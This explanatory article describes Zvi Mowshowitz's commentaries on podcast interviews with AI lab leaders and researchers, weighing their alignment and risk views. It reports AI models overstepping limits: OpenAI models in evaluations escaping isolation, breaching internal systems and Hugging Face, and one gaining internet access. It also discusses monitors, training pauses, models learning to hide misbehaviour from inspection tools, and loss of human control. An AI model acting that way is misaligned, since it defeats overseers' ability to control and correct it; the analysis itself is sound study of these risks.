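# Zvi Mowshowitz's commentaries on podcast interviews with AI lab leaders

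## What are these posts, and how does Mowshowitz write them?

Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter that follows artificial intelligence week by week. Clearer Thinking, a podcast that has interviewed him, says he was previously a professional trader, game designer and competitor, and startup founder. By August 2026 he was publishing five or more long posts a week, according to the notes to *Pick Your Poison*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast with him. He said there that he now has AI models check his finished drafts for typos, doubtful facts and weak spots. He does not want them to write the posts, however good they become, because he works out what he thinks by writing.

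Mowshowitz calls some of these commentaries podcast posts. In each one, he goes through a long interview point by point, reporting what the speakers said and responding to it. Most of the interviews come from the podcast of Dwarkesh Patel, who talks at length with AI researchers, company heads, economists and historians. Mowshowitz thinks highly of Patel, whom he called "the true tech media" in *On Llama-3 and Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast with Zuckerberg*, from April 2024.

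Guests sometimes read the posts. In Marginal Revolution's *Zvi Mowshowitz covers my podcast with Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen linked to Mowshowitz's post and called it "very long, very detailed, and very good." He reprinted a passage in which Mowshowitz complains that Cowen misinterprets a few statements.

A few terms come up in nearly every post. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers or users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, though speakers use different thresholds. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. *Mundane AI* is Mowshowitz's term for AI that is useful or harmful in ordinary ways and does not threaten human control. He repeatedly complains that guests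 predict AGI or superintelligence and then describe a future that contains only mundane AI.

### Which interviews he covers

The table lists the main podcast posts about people who build AI or study its risks, ordered by post date. Patel conducted every interview except the one with Altman, which Lex Fridman hosted.

| Post | Guest | Position at the time |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI |
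| April 2024 | Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta |
| May 2024 | John Schulman | OpenAI cofounder and senior researcher |
| December 2025 | Ilya Sutskever | Head of Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a research company |
| February 2026 | Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic |
| February 2026 | Elon Musk | Head of xAI, Tesla and SpaceX |
| April 2026 | Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia, which designs AI chips |
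| August 2026 | Ryan Greenblatt | Chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group |

Huang and Greenblatt do not lead AI labs. Huang sells chips to the labs, and Greenblatt studies how their systems might go wrong. Schulman was a senior figure at OpenAI but did not run it.

Mowshowitz has no formal rule for choosing which interviews to cover. His three posts from early 2026 begin with the remark that some podcasts are "self-recommending," meaning that the guest and host are reason enough to analyse the conversation in detail. He gave a fuller reason in *On Lex Fridman's Second Podcast with Altman* (2024), where he said it is important to understand "where Altman's head is at." Timing also mattered for Patel's interview with Schulman. When it was recorded, Schulman's job was to shape the behaviour of OpenAI's current models. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the company's work on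 controlling future systems, then left, and Schulman became head of alignment. *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with OpenAI's John Schulman* (2024) calls the recording a "golden opportunity" because it showed what Schulman thought before he knew he would take the job.

### The layout of a post

Mowshowitz usually opens with a list or short essay giving his conclusions from the interview, followed by detailed notes. In the notes, main bullets report what a speaker said, and the bullets nested under them give Mowshowitz's reply. He warns each time that he has left out some points, so a topic's absence from the notes is weak evidence that nobody raised it.

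His posts on Musk, Huang and Greenblatt also put direct quotations in quotation marks, and readers should treat everything else as paraphrase. His replies range from one word to several paragraphs. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, a main bullet quotes Musk's prediction that space will be the cheapest place to run AI in "36 months or less." Mowshowitz replies "No" underneath and adds that Manifold, a prediction market, put the chance at 19%. For parts of the interview, he dropped the bullets and printed long stretches of transcript because he could hardly believe what he was reading and wanted readers to see the words.

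This layout makes it fairly easy to tell the guest's views from Mowshowitz's in the notes, but the takeaways at the top mix the two. In the Amodei post, the first takeaway reports that Amodei stands by his forecasts of very rapid progress, and the next is Mowshowitz's judgement that Anthropic's actions "do not seem to fully reflect this optimism." Mowshowitz also puts his opinions in the main bullets, often as a single adverb. He writes that Amodei "correctly" rejects one idea and "(correctly)" calls a proposed Tennessee law dumb.

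Mowshowitz has changed his format over the years. For *On Dwarkesh's 3rd Podcast With Tyler Cowen* (2024), he mostly wrote his notes as he listened and kept them in order so people could read them during the interview, after it or instead of it. Two months later, for the Zuckerberg interview, he put the overview after the notes. He also edited the notes to reflect what he had since learned about Llama 3, the AI model Meta was releasing that day, and said he had put readability ahead of purity. In the Schulman post of May 2024, he moved his conclusions to the top and promised timestamped comments so readers could find the part of the recording he was responding to. He used timestamps again for a later conversation between Patel and Cowen. He spent several hours on its first fifteen minutes but still called the post "low effort" because he was writing down his reactions in real time.

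By December 2025, Mowshowitz had switched to section titles to show which part of the recording he was discussing. Most of the headings in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever* come from Patel's transcript, such as "Emotions and value functions" and "What are we scaling?" But in February 2026 Mowshowitz went back to writing his own headings for the Amodei interview. He used "Does Not Compute" for a section that Patel had titled "If AGI is imminent, why not buy more compute?" in *Dario Amodei*.

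In the Greenblatt post of August 2026, he made it an explicit rule to take section titles from the transcript "whenever possible" to help readers find their way. That interview was a debate about recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI systems will do the research that produces better AI systems, with Patel as the sceptic. The headings follow Patel's, from "Aligned to whom?" to "From reward hacking to takeover." Within sections, Mowshowitz put the remarks in what he considered a logical order, which was not always the order of the conversation. Readers checking a paraphrase can therefore find the right part of the transcript easily but may have to search it for the sentence.

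Many posts also include material from outside the interview. The Sutskever post has a bonus section on an essay by Patel about AI progress. The Musk post ends with a postscript on safety at xAI and Musk's attacks on an Anthropic employee. The Zuckerberg post covers the interview only in its first part and reviews Llama 3 in the rest.

### Bounded distrust

A company head who gives an interview has a product, a share price or a reputation to protect. Mowshowitz therefore reads such interviews with *bounded distrust*, which means asking which kinds of falsehood a speaker he does not fully trust will and will not tell. The blogger Scott Alexander named the idea in a 2022 essay about how to read the news. The bounds differ from person to person, and in 2026 Mowshowitz set them out separately for Musk and Huang.

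Mowshowitz calls Musk "an unreliable narrator" who often says things that an ordinary effort would show to be false, even when he is clearly not joking. He gives no weight to Musk's timelines and says other kinds of statement deserve trust "to varying degrees," which he doesn't specify. Mowshowitz also distinguishes between kinds of false statement. Some help Musk's companies. Some are beliefs that Musk seems to hold sincerely but that Mowshowitz considers very wrong. Others gain Musk nothing, and he makes them when he is "on tilt," poker slang for playing badly while upset. On data centres in space, Mowshowitz writes that he can trust neither Musk's judgement nor Musk's willingness to say what he really thinks.

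In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, Mowshowitz expects Huang to make self-serving arguments and frame things aggressively, but not to make provably false factual claims or absurd predictions. When Huang says that China makes 60% of the world's mainstream chips and has half of its AI researchers, Mowshowitz accepts that the figures are probably true but rejects the conclusion that China already has all the chips it needs. He thinks Huang mostly stayed within those expectations, though "some whoppers" came close to violating them. He also discloses that he owns Nvidia shares.

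Mowshowitz bases both sets of rules on his own sense of each man's record. He states them near the top of the post without listing the past statements that led him to them, so a reader who follows the rules is also trusting his memory.

### One forecast, from transcript to verdict

Amodei's forecast about computer code shows how an interview changes when it becomes a podcast post. In the February 2026 conversation, he said that AI was "already almost there" for software engineering, and Patel asked by what measure. Patel objected that the share of code a machine writes is a poor measure of productivity, because compilers, the programs that turn a programmer's text into machine instructions, could be said to write all of it.

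Amodei agreed. He said he had predicted eight or nine months earlier that AI would be writing 90% of the lines of code within three to six months. "That happened, at least at some places," he told Patel, citing Anthropic and many of the people using its models. But he called it a very weak criterion, and complained that people had taken him to mean that 90% of software engineers would become unnecessary. He then described a scale. The model first writes 90% of the code, then all of it. Next it does 90% of an engineer's tasks from end to end, including setting up computing clusters, testing features and writing memos, and then 100% of today's tasks. Even then, he said, engineers would have new, higher-level things to do. At the far end of the scale, demand for software engineers falls by 90%, which Amodei thinks will happen.

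Mowshowitz put most of this into one main bullet. By his account, Amodei said that the forecast had come true at Anthropic and that "100% of today's SWE tasks are done by the models," that none of this was true overall yet, and that people had read too much into the prediction. (SWE stands for software engineering.) Mowshowitz quotes the words about SWE tasks exactly but changes their meaning. In the transcript, Amodei is naming a step on the scale, and his next sentence begins "Even when that happens." In the paraphrase, the words become a claim about what Anthropic's models already do. Mowshowitz quotes the next sentence too, but in a separate bullet, where readers can't tell what "that" refers to. The main bullet also leaves out the customers, who were part of Amodei's case that the forecast had come true.

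The nested replies begin, "The prediction was still clearly wrong." That judgment holds up even without the faulty paraphrase. By Amodei's own dating, the six months had ended two or three months before the interview, and even then he claimed success only in some places, though the forecast as he restated it had no such limit.

Mowshowitz puts much of the error down to *diffusion*, the spread of a technology through the economy, which lags behind what the technology can do. On this account, Amodei was closer to the truth about what the models could write than about how quickly programmers would let them write it. Amodei's own remarks in the interview support this reading. He told Patel that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is extremely easy to set up, but that large enterprises still adopt such products many months after individual developers and young startups do, partly because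 the products have to go through the enterprise's legal department. Mowshowitz also counts the forecast as "less wrong" than the predictions of people who expected little from AI coding. He agrees with Amodei that the step from 90% to 100% is a large one, and calls this standard bottleneck theory, because as long as a person has to supply the last tenth, that person limits how fast the work gets done.

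He then gives Amodei credit for candour. If everyone else says five years and you privately expect three to six months, he argues, you can say two years and still look brilliant when it happens early. Saying "three to six months" brings little extra reward and a real chance of looking foolish, so a person does it only out of "a kind of epistemic honesty." This is the weakest of his replies, because Anthropic sells a coding model, and a startling forecast about AI-written code is good publicity whether or not it comes true.

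Mowshowitz does consider that interest a little later, when Amodei estimates that current coding models speed up work by only 15% to 20%. He notes that such a low estimate goes against Amodei's interests, which would normally be a reason to believe it. But he still doesn't believe it, and puts his own speedup at more than 500%.

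## What alignment plans did he find when research leaders were interviewed?

Mowshowitz judged in May 2024 that John Schulman had no good plan for aligning AI that is more capable than people, and he reached nearly the same verdict on Ilya Sutskever in December 2025. Both knew this, which he thought put them ahead of most others in similar positions. Both also hoped to get through by *incremental deployment*, which means releasing stronger systems in steps so that society can see each one and respond. Much of his argument with them is about whether that can work.

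### Schulman's plan for early AGI

In *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Patel asked what OpenAI would do if AGI arrived within about a year. Schulman said the company might slow training and deployment a little until it was pretty sure it could handle the system safely. Patel said OpenAI was presumably careful already and asked what being careful would mean. Schulman answered that it might mean not training the next, smarter version, training it in a proper sandbox (an environment sealed off from other computers), or not deploying it at scale.

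Patel then asked Schulman to suppose that rival companies had caught up. Schulman said the larger developers would need to agree on limits to training or deployment, because otherwise the race to stay ahead might compromise safety. He thought a deal was possible, since few organisations can train the largest models, but he wasn't sure how long it would hold. Patel asked three times what everyone would be waiting for, and the third time Schulman said, "I don't have a good answer to that."

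He hoped never to need such a pause. He wanted companies to keep releasing slightly better systems, with safety improving in step with capability, and to slow down if things started to look scary. If capability jumped suddenly, he proposed testing the system in simulated deployments harsher than the real one, monitoring it closely and using several layers of defence.

Mowshowitz wrote that he had never heard a good plan for AGI arriving early in several places at once. He thought Schulman's ideas were about as helpful as one could hope for, but that Schulman would slow down far too little. In his view, OpenAI assumed that change would be gradual and that past techniques would keep working. He predicted that scaled-up versions of today's messy methods would fail against a system that can outsmart the people running it.

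The criticism about assumptions is a little too broad. Schulman did say what he would do about a sudden jump, and he told Patel that current methods "might not be completely sufficient" for high-stakes uses. But everything he proposed for the jump was a stronger version of what AI companies were already doing in 2024, so the criticism does apply to his proposals.

Patel's last question was when AI would take Schulman's job. "Maybe five years," Schulman said. Mowshowitz thought Schulman had not taken in what this would mean. Schulman's job is building frontier AI, so a system that could do it could also work on its own successors. Yet he had spent much of the interview describing people who direct helpful assistants, and firms in which humans still make the important decisions. Mowshowitz suspects that Schulman and others at OpenAI were using a weak definition of AGI. Schulman's answer does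 sit uneasily with the future he described, but three words at the end of a long interview are weak evidence of what he had thought through.

Some readers on LessWrong, where Mowshowitz also publishes his posts, thought he had been too kind to Schulman. One complained about all the maybes attached to what ought to be basic precautions, and shuddered to think what answers would have disappointed Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz had written in the post that he didn't find it plausible that anyone willing to work on making OpenAI's models more capable would understand safety much better than this. He was comparing Schulman with the other people who might have got the job, but he mostly agreed with the reader that the answers weren't good enough for the job itself.

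### Can a bounded task lead to trouble?

Schulman was more confident about *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to call for the same means, such as gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. He said a model trained on human ratings is only trying to write something people will approve of. A model that takes a long series of actions with tools might do "a lot of wacky things" to reach its result, but he found it hard to imagine why one with a well-specified task, such as coding an app, would first want to take over the world. He accepted, though, that an order like "make money" could lead to nefarious behaviour.

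Mowshowitz called this answer worrisome. According to him, Schulman dismisses both the concern that an AI with a bounded task would go outside its scope and the danger that it would do wacky things. Schulman had raised the wacky behaviour himself, which the post does not make clear. He doubted only that the model would have any aim beyond a good result.

Mowshowitz credited Schulman with a basic but not yet deep understanding of the key concepts. A LessWrong reader asked what deeper understanding of instrumental convergence Schulman was missing, but decided on rereading that the remark was probably about alignment in general. One plausible answer to the reader's question is that a model can cause trouble without any goal beyond its task, because extra access or a way around an obstacle helps with almost any long task.

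OpenAI's models later went well past the limits of a task, a possibility Mowshowitz thought Schulman was too quick to dismiss. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cybersecurity evaluations in which models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. The comparison with coding an app isn't exact, because the evaluations were about hacking and OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to test them fully. The models also did nothing close to taking over the world, the outcome Schulman had found hard to imagine.

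In September 2026 OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over a milder form of the same problem. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour.

### What OpenAI did two years later

Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024, about three months after he took over alignment. Mowshowitz had hoped a cofounder would have the standing to fight for resources and procedures and to raise the alarm about a model if necessary.

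In 2026 OpenAI took several of the steps that Schulman had qualified with "maybe." Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported the first pause in August, after the Hugging Face break-in. Under the new procedures, automated monitors alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they must immediately pause the training run or evaluation.

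The second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, covered training and evaluation of the most capable models. OpenAI had found that a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, says that since then frontier training has run without a live internet connection, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

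In 2024, Schulman listed much the same measures: pausing training, sandboxing the model, watching it closely and holding back its release. He had in mind a company slowing down because AGI had come early, but OpenAI slowed down because its models had already got past their controls.

Patel's question about what a pause is waiting for now has a partial answer. During the September pause, the company said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, Beaumont reported. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the same month, goes further and says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts. Ideally these would be *safety cases*, comprehensive, evidence-based arguments about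 risk that other safety-critical industries use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. The company can now describe the kind of argument that should precede further training, but the question of what evidence would show that a much smarter model is safe is as open as it was when Patel asked Schulman.

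The agreement between companies that Schulman thought necessary has made less progress. At a staff meeting, Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). But Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that when OpenAI announced its August pause, Anthropic's position was that its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require one.

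### Sutskever wants people to see it

Safe Superintelligence, Sutskever's company, had planned to build superintelligence without selling weaker products first. In *Ilya Sutskever*, Patel asked whether that was still the plan, and Sutskever answered, "Maybe." Staying out of the market spares a company from intense competition and the difficult trade-offs that come with it. But over the previous year Sutskever had come to place more importance on deploying AI "incrementally and in advance."

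His reason was that very powerful AI is hard to imagine, even for most people who work on AI. He compared it to talking about being old and frail when you aren't. You can try to picture it, but then you come back to your present reality. He said that reading an essay about a powerful AI has far less effect than watching one work. He predicted that once AI became visibly powerful, governments and the public would want to act, fierce competitors would start to collaborate on safety, and the labs would become "much more paranoid." For now, he said, AI's mistakes keep it from feeling powerful.

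Sutskever favoured building an AI that is robustly aligned to care about sentient life. He thought this might be easier than making it care about humans alone, because the AI would itself be sentient, and minds tend to model others with the same circuits they use to model themselves. Patel objected that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so this was an odd goal for anyone who wants humans to keep control. Sutskever granted that it might not be the best criterion. Mowshowitz similarly doesn't see why people would keep control, or even survive for long, among AIs that have no special concern for them.

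Sutskever also wished someone could cap the power of the strongest superintelligence, but said he wasn't sure how. Mowshowitz doesn't know either, and doubts the idea is coherent. When Sutskever added that "some kind of agreement" would be nice, Mowshowitz took him to mean an agreement between the AIs and replied that it would probably leave humans out. Sutskever hadn't said who the parties would be, and could equally have meant companies or governments.

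Mowshowitz's argument about convergence is stronger. Sutskever expected the companies to end up with the same alignment strategy. He described it as finding some way to talk to each other and making the first real superintelligence care for sentient life, care for people, be democratic, or some combination. Most of that is a goal, as Mowshowitz points out, and companies can agree on a goal without having a method to achieve it.

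Mowshowitz says in his summary that Sutskever "essentially despairs" of having a substantive plan beyond showing people the AI, but this leaves out Sutskever's research. Sutskever suggested that alignment is hard partly because AI systems generalise unreliably, so a system might learn human values in training and then fail to apply them in new settings. He said his company was working on generalisation, so its technical research could also be its alignment research. Mowshowitz mostly answers that these points are familiar and that humans don't generalise very well either. It is fair to say that Sutskever's research isn't yet a plan, since he called the important questions "still unanswerable." But it was the most specific thing he offered, and it deserved a longer reply.

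### Would seeing it be soon enough?

Mowshowitz thinks incremental deployment is a defeatist plan. He argues that if people can respond to powerful AI only after seeing it in action, they will probably have lost most, and perhaps all, of their ability to steer it by then. He uses the comparison with old age against this approach, since by the same logic nobody could plan for being old until they knew what it was like.

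Patel made a better case for gradual release than either of his guests. He couldn't think of another field of engineering in which people had made a product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aircraft crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are much harder to find. In both cases, people used the product, noticed failures and fixed them. He added that superintelligence may also cause harm through uses nobody can foresee, and that gradual access gives everyone time to prepare. The alternative is to develop systems in private and release everything at once, and Schulman worried that holding them back would create a "big buildup in potential energy."

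This kind of learning works when each failure is survivable, someone notices it, and the fix still holds for the next version. Mowshowitz's complaint about Schulman was that many such assumptions could fail at once when an AI is capable enough to be properly dangerous. A plane crash doesn't make the next plane harder to ground, but a capable enough AI might hide its failures or resist correction. Learning from failure therefore depends on AI passing through a stage when it is powerful enough to frighten people into acting but still weak enough for them to stop it.

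The events of 2026 are some evidence that people do become more responsible as AI advances. OpenAI's models alarmed the company while it could still switch them off, and Altman joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown. Mowshowitz's December 2025 remark that people did not seem to become more responsible described the record up to then, but Sutskever's prediction looks better now. It is less clear how much the alarm has changed what companies do. Axios observed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases but that neither was stopping. Both of OpenAI's pauses were over within about two weeks.

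The August incident also shows that incremental deployment can't prevent a model from causing harm during testing. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the model that escaped its sandbox had not been released. Releasing systems in steps can teach the public what AI is capable of, but Mowshowitz is right that it isn't enough. He is too harsh when he describes it as "the plan of not having a plan," because OpenAI's new controls came from watching a weaker system fail while there was still time to respond.

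### Losing control without a takeover

Sutskever also worried about what happens if alignment succeeds. He imagined every person having an AI that earns money for them, argues for their interests in politics and sends back a short report, and they tell it to keep going. He said that person is no longer a participant and is in a precarious position. His solution, which he said twice he didn't like, was for people to become part AI through what he called "Neuralink++," after the brain-implant company, so that they understand whatever the AI understands.

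Mowshowitz gave the interviewee "big points" for admitting that nobody knows a great solution, then took the worry further. He argues that even if every step is voluntary and nothing goes wrong, people could hand over more and more actions and decisions because the AIs do them better, and those who refuse would fall behind. The AIs would gain autonomy, better positions and a growing share of power and wealth.

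Patel had made much the same argument to Schulman in 2024, using Amdahl's law, a rule about bottlenecks in computing. He argued that if AI makes everything else in a firm ten times more efficient, the humans who must approve the firm's decisions become the bottleneck, and a rival without them wins. He said the same applied to countries. Schulman replied that governments would then have to forbid companies with no humans in the loop. Patel asked how anyone would monitor every firm, and what would happen if China declined. Schulman said that either every country or every company that supplies the models would have to agree, and he conceded that this would be "non-trivial."

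Schulman's better reply was that AI-run firms might do well most of the time but fail badly in some strange situation, and that legal liability would give people a reason to keep watch. This would slow the shift to AI-run firms but might not stop it. A cautious firm could lose its customers before its AI-run rivals failed, and Schulman himself expected AI-run firms to "look better in the short term."

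Mowshowitz's argument skips a step between delegating decisions and losing control. If each AI follows its owner's orders, the wealth it manages still belongs to the owner, who can in principle give it new orders. Owners lose control only if they can no longer judge what the AI is doing, or would lose too much by overruling it. Sutskever's example of the short report shows how the first could happen, and competition could cause the second.

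Mowshowitz says brain implants would not meaningfully solve any of these problems, but he doesn't give his reasons. Patel's bottleneck argument suggests one. A person who has to take in everything the AI understands before acting would probably be slower than an AI that acts alone, and would face the same pressure to let the AI act without them.

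## What did he find when chief executives were asked about AI risk?

Like the researchers, the chief executives had no plan that satisfied Mowshowitz. Mark Zuckerberg would not say what would make a model too dangerous to release. Elon Musk proposed a way to keep people safe, but Mowshowitz thinks it would not achieve that. Dario Amodei said almost nothing about alignment in a long interview. Mowshowitz accuses him of deliberately avoiding hard trade-offs, a charge that can be tested against Amodei's later essays.

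### Altman and Zuckerberg

Mowshowitz thought Lex Fridman had asked Sam Altman harder questions than expected and got genuine answers, though no single thing stood out. On The Lex Fridman Podcast, Altman said he expected the road to AGI to be "a giant power struggle." By Mowshowitz's account, Altman had also begun to think more about bad scenarios. Mowshowitz welcomed this, because he wants anyone building AGI to be "paranoid about things going horribly wrong." A LessWrong reader replied that Mowshowitz and Altman were worried about different things. Altman's remark about a power struggle supports the reader, since a fight over who controls AGI can make a chief executive warier of other people without making him warier of the AI.

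Zuckerberg's interview came out with Llama 3, whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, Meta was giving away. Anyone with a copy can run the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and Meta can't take it back. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Mark Zuckerberg*, he said Meta had not committed to releasing everything. It would hold a model back after "some qualitative change" in what the model could do, if release seemed irresponsible. When the host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked for an example, Zuckerberg said that was hard to answer in the abstract, and that what mattered was which behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate. He pointed to social media, where Meta had sorted harmful behaviour into 18 or 19 categories and built AI systems to catch it.

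Patel asked about a future model that could look at a failed smallpox sample and explain what to change. Users can remove the training that makes an open model refuse such requests. Zuckerberg agreed that this was an issue, but he worried more about an untrustworthy government or company having far stronger AI than everyone else, and he thought open models would let everyone strengthen their defences together. Patel asked whether that would work against bioweapons. Zuckerberg said he didn't know whether everything worked that way, and suggested leaving certain knowledge out of the training.

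Mowshowitz wrote that Zuckerberg "kept dodging" and gave no idea how he thinks about catastrophic risk or what he would treat as a warning sign. Mowshowitz's explanation was that Zuckerberg does not believe dangerous capabilities will come. The transcript mostly supports this. Zuckerberg expected energy shortages and other physical limits to slow AI progress, thought runaway progress was unlikely, and believed that intelligence was turning out to be separable from agency.

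Zuckerberg did name his biggest fear and offer a test of sorts, so "no idea" is too strong. But the test only works for a service Meta runs itself, such as Facebook, where it can change its systems when a new kind of abuse appears. With weights that strangers have downloaded, Meta would have to know before release what it couldn't mitigate afterwards. Mowshowitz suspects that he and Zuckerberg might not disagree much about which capabilities would make release unwise, which he considers all the more reason to spell them out.

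### Musk wants a curious AI

Musk doesn't expect people to stay in charge. He told Patel and his co-host, John Collison, that it would be foolish to assume anyone could control AI once there was a million times more silicon intelligence than biological. Mowshowitz gives Musk a lot of credit for admitting this, but notes that he still plans to build such AI. Mowshowitz also quotes Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, who pointed out that people could do the obvious thing and call for an international ban on developing superintelligence.

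If people can't control AI, their safety depends on what it values. Musk wants it to value understanding the universe, which is xAI's mission. He argued that understanding requires intelligence and, he thinks, consciousness, so an AI with this aim would spread both. He said it would also be curious about where humanity is going, so it would want humanity to keep expanding. It would also have to seek the truth rigorously, because a deluded mind only thinks it understands. Patel said that understanding the universe, spreading intelligence and spreading humans looked like three different aims. Musk answered that the first covers the other two.

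Mowshowitz argues that the mission of understanding the universe needs humans only if they have to be the ones who understand it. If any mind will do, AI could carry on alone, since Musk himself predicts that it will be more intelligent than people and also conscious. Mowshowitz adds that an AI's curiosity about humanity doesn't help, because "where will humanity go?" is easiest to answer if the answer is "nowhere." An AI might also change the universe to make it easier to understand, mostly in ways people wouldn't want.

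Musk also said that people would be more interesting to an AI than rocks. Mowshowitz replies that this changes the AI's aim from understanding the universe to observing interesting things, and that rocks are the wrong comparison. An AI maximizing interest would compare humanity with everything else it could do with the same energy. Even if humanity somehow won that comparison, the AI might rearrange people's lives to make them more interesting to watch, and they might not enjoy it. Musk thought robots would be less interesting because they are all the same, but Mowshowitz asks why the AI wouldn't make different ones. He adds that Musk has to explain how the aim he proposes avoids instrumental convergence, since an AI trying to understand everything would have many uses for the resources people depend on.

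These are good objections to any plan in which people survive because they serve the AI's real purpose, since people would be safe only until something else served it better. They are weaker against another part of the proposal, in which Musk says he will tell Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness because "that's your daddy." Mowshowitz calls this "profoundly unserious," though Musk is at least trying to make the AI care about people directly. But if Grok needs the instruction, then curiosity wasn't protecting anyone, and Musk barely explained how he would make Grok keep following it.

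The closest he came to a method was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He praised Anthropic's work on it and wanted good debuggers that could trace a mistake to its cause. Mowshowitz fears he would use "The Most Forbidden Technique," training a model against the tools used to inspect it. This could teach the model to hide its misbehaviour from those tools.

One of Musk's own examples also counts against relying on a love of truth. He said physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had to be very truth-seeking to make anything work, and that being stuck in a system doesn't mean believing in it. Patel answered that Wernher von Braun, the rocket engineer Musk had mentioned, still helped the Nazis. Mowshowitz took Musk to mean that of course such people worked for the Nazis, since they had no other way to do physics. That is a hostile reading, because Musk was talking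 about people who couldn't escape. Still, von Braun was right about rockets and built them for a terrible regime, so seeking the truth doesn't guarantee good behaviour.

Musk's example of success was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which enormously capable AIs look after a contented human population. Mowshowitz doesn't think such a society would be stable. He also finds it fairly dystopian, because hardly any of its humans' lives make a difference.

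Mowshowitz writes in his takeaways that Musk "does not seem so concerned about whether humans survive." This is harsher than the transcript he prints, in which Musk calls himself "very pro-human" and says he wants to ensure that humans are "along for the ride." Mowshowitz later softens his claim, saying Musk would prefer people to survive but isn't "all that torn up about it." He makes a stronger criticism when he says Musk's worries don't fit together. Musk named government as perhaps the biggest danger in AI and robotics, which is odd if he also expects AI to be in charge of everyone, governments included.

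### Who works on safety at xAI?

In the postscript, Mowshowitz asks whether xAI has anyone to carry out a safety plan. He quotes reporting by Hayden Field of The Verge. A former employee told Field, "Safety is a dead org at xAI." A second source said engineers pushed their work straight to production and that for a long time no human reviewed it. Field also noticed that an organisation chart Musk had shared did not include a safety team.

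Mowshowitz posted some of these quotes on Twitter, and Musk replied that at xAI "everyone's job is safety" and that safety was not the job of "some fake department" without power. He added that Tesla and SpaceX have no safety teams and make the safest car and the safest rocket.

Mowshowitz says SpaceX and Tesla do have dedicated safety teams. He is convincing about SpaceX, which he says has a flight safety team and a mission assurance team. His case on Tesla is weaker. He cites its Environmental, Health & Safety Team, but teams with that name usually protect workers and sites. He also disputes the claim about the safest car by reporting what four chatbots picked. His main argument, which doesn't depend on either example, is that companies employ people to work only on security or quality even though those, like safety, are everyone's job.

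Field's sources were anonymous, and the one known to have left may have had a grievance. But Musk defended the absence of a safety team rather than denying it, and he ignored the claim about unreviewed work.

Around the same time, Musk attacked Amanda Askell, the architect of Claude's constitution at Anthropic, saying that people without children "lack a stake in the future." Mowshowitz thought this was especially unhinged because, in his view, Musk was helping to bring about a future without humans.

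### What Amodei said about risk

Mowshowitz says the Amodei interview downplayed catastrophic risk and contained "essentially no talk about alignment at all." He compares this to the dog that didn't bark in the Sherlock Holmes story, where the silence was a clue.

His own notes show that the subject did come up. Patel asked what to do once there were lots of misaligned or crazy AIs around. Amodei rejected the idea that many different AIs would keep one another in check, which had been part of Zuckerberg's case for open models. In the short run, he relied on alignment work and classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs. In the long run, he said, the world would need governance and some sort of monitoring system that respected civil liberties, and would have to work it out very fast. If attack proved easier than defence, countries would have to coordinate on defences.

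Patel also asked about Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how its model should think and behave. He asked why Claude should have values of its own when it could simply do what users want. Amodei briefly made the case for virtue ethics, which emphasizes good character more than rules or orders. Mowshowitz agrees but notes that Amodei didn't explain why obedience to users is "ultimately doomed" as an approach.

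Amodei described three feedback loops for deciding on the principles. Anthropic can revise its constitution, and different companies can publish constitutions for people to compare. Society can also have a say, ideally through representative governments, though he thought legislation was too slow for that at present. Patel liked the second loop best. Mowshowitz likes the first two but opposes the third because he thinks the public doesn't understand how any of this works and would choose badly even by its own standards.

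The interview covered what Claude should value, but not how Anthropic would get a far more capable model to hold those values, or how it would find out if the model didn't. Sutskever had left out much the same thing.

Mowshowitz thinks Amodei is "dodging the difficult questions" because Amodei considers it the right strategy. Any plan with a chance of working, Mowshowitz argues, forces a choice between things people hold sacred, and spelling out that choice would produce "very nasty pull quotes." For example, Amodei asked for both monitoring and civil liberties without saying which should take priority, but a system that could catch every dangerous AI would probably have to watch a great deal of private computing. Mowshowitz calls the dodge reasonable but warns that the trade-offs get worse the longer anyone waits to make them.

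Mowshowitz saw the same habit when Amodei discussed China. Amodei defended export controls on chips by warning of conflict between powers and of governments that use AI to oppress their own people. Mowshowitz thinks existential risk is a better argument for the controls, but he understands why Amodei didn't make it, given the politics.

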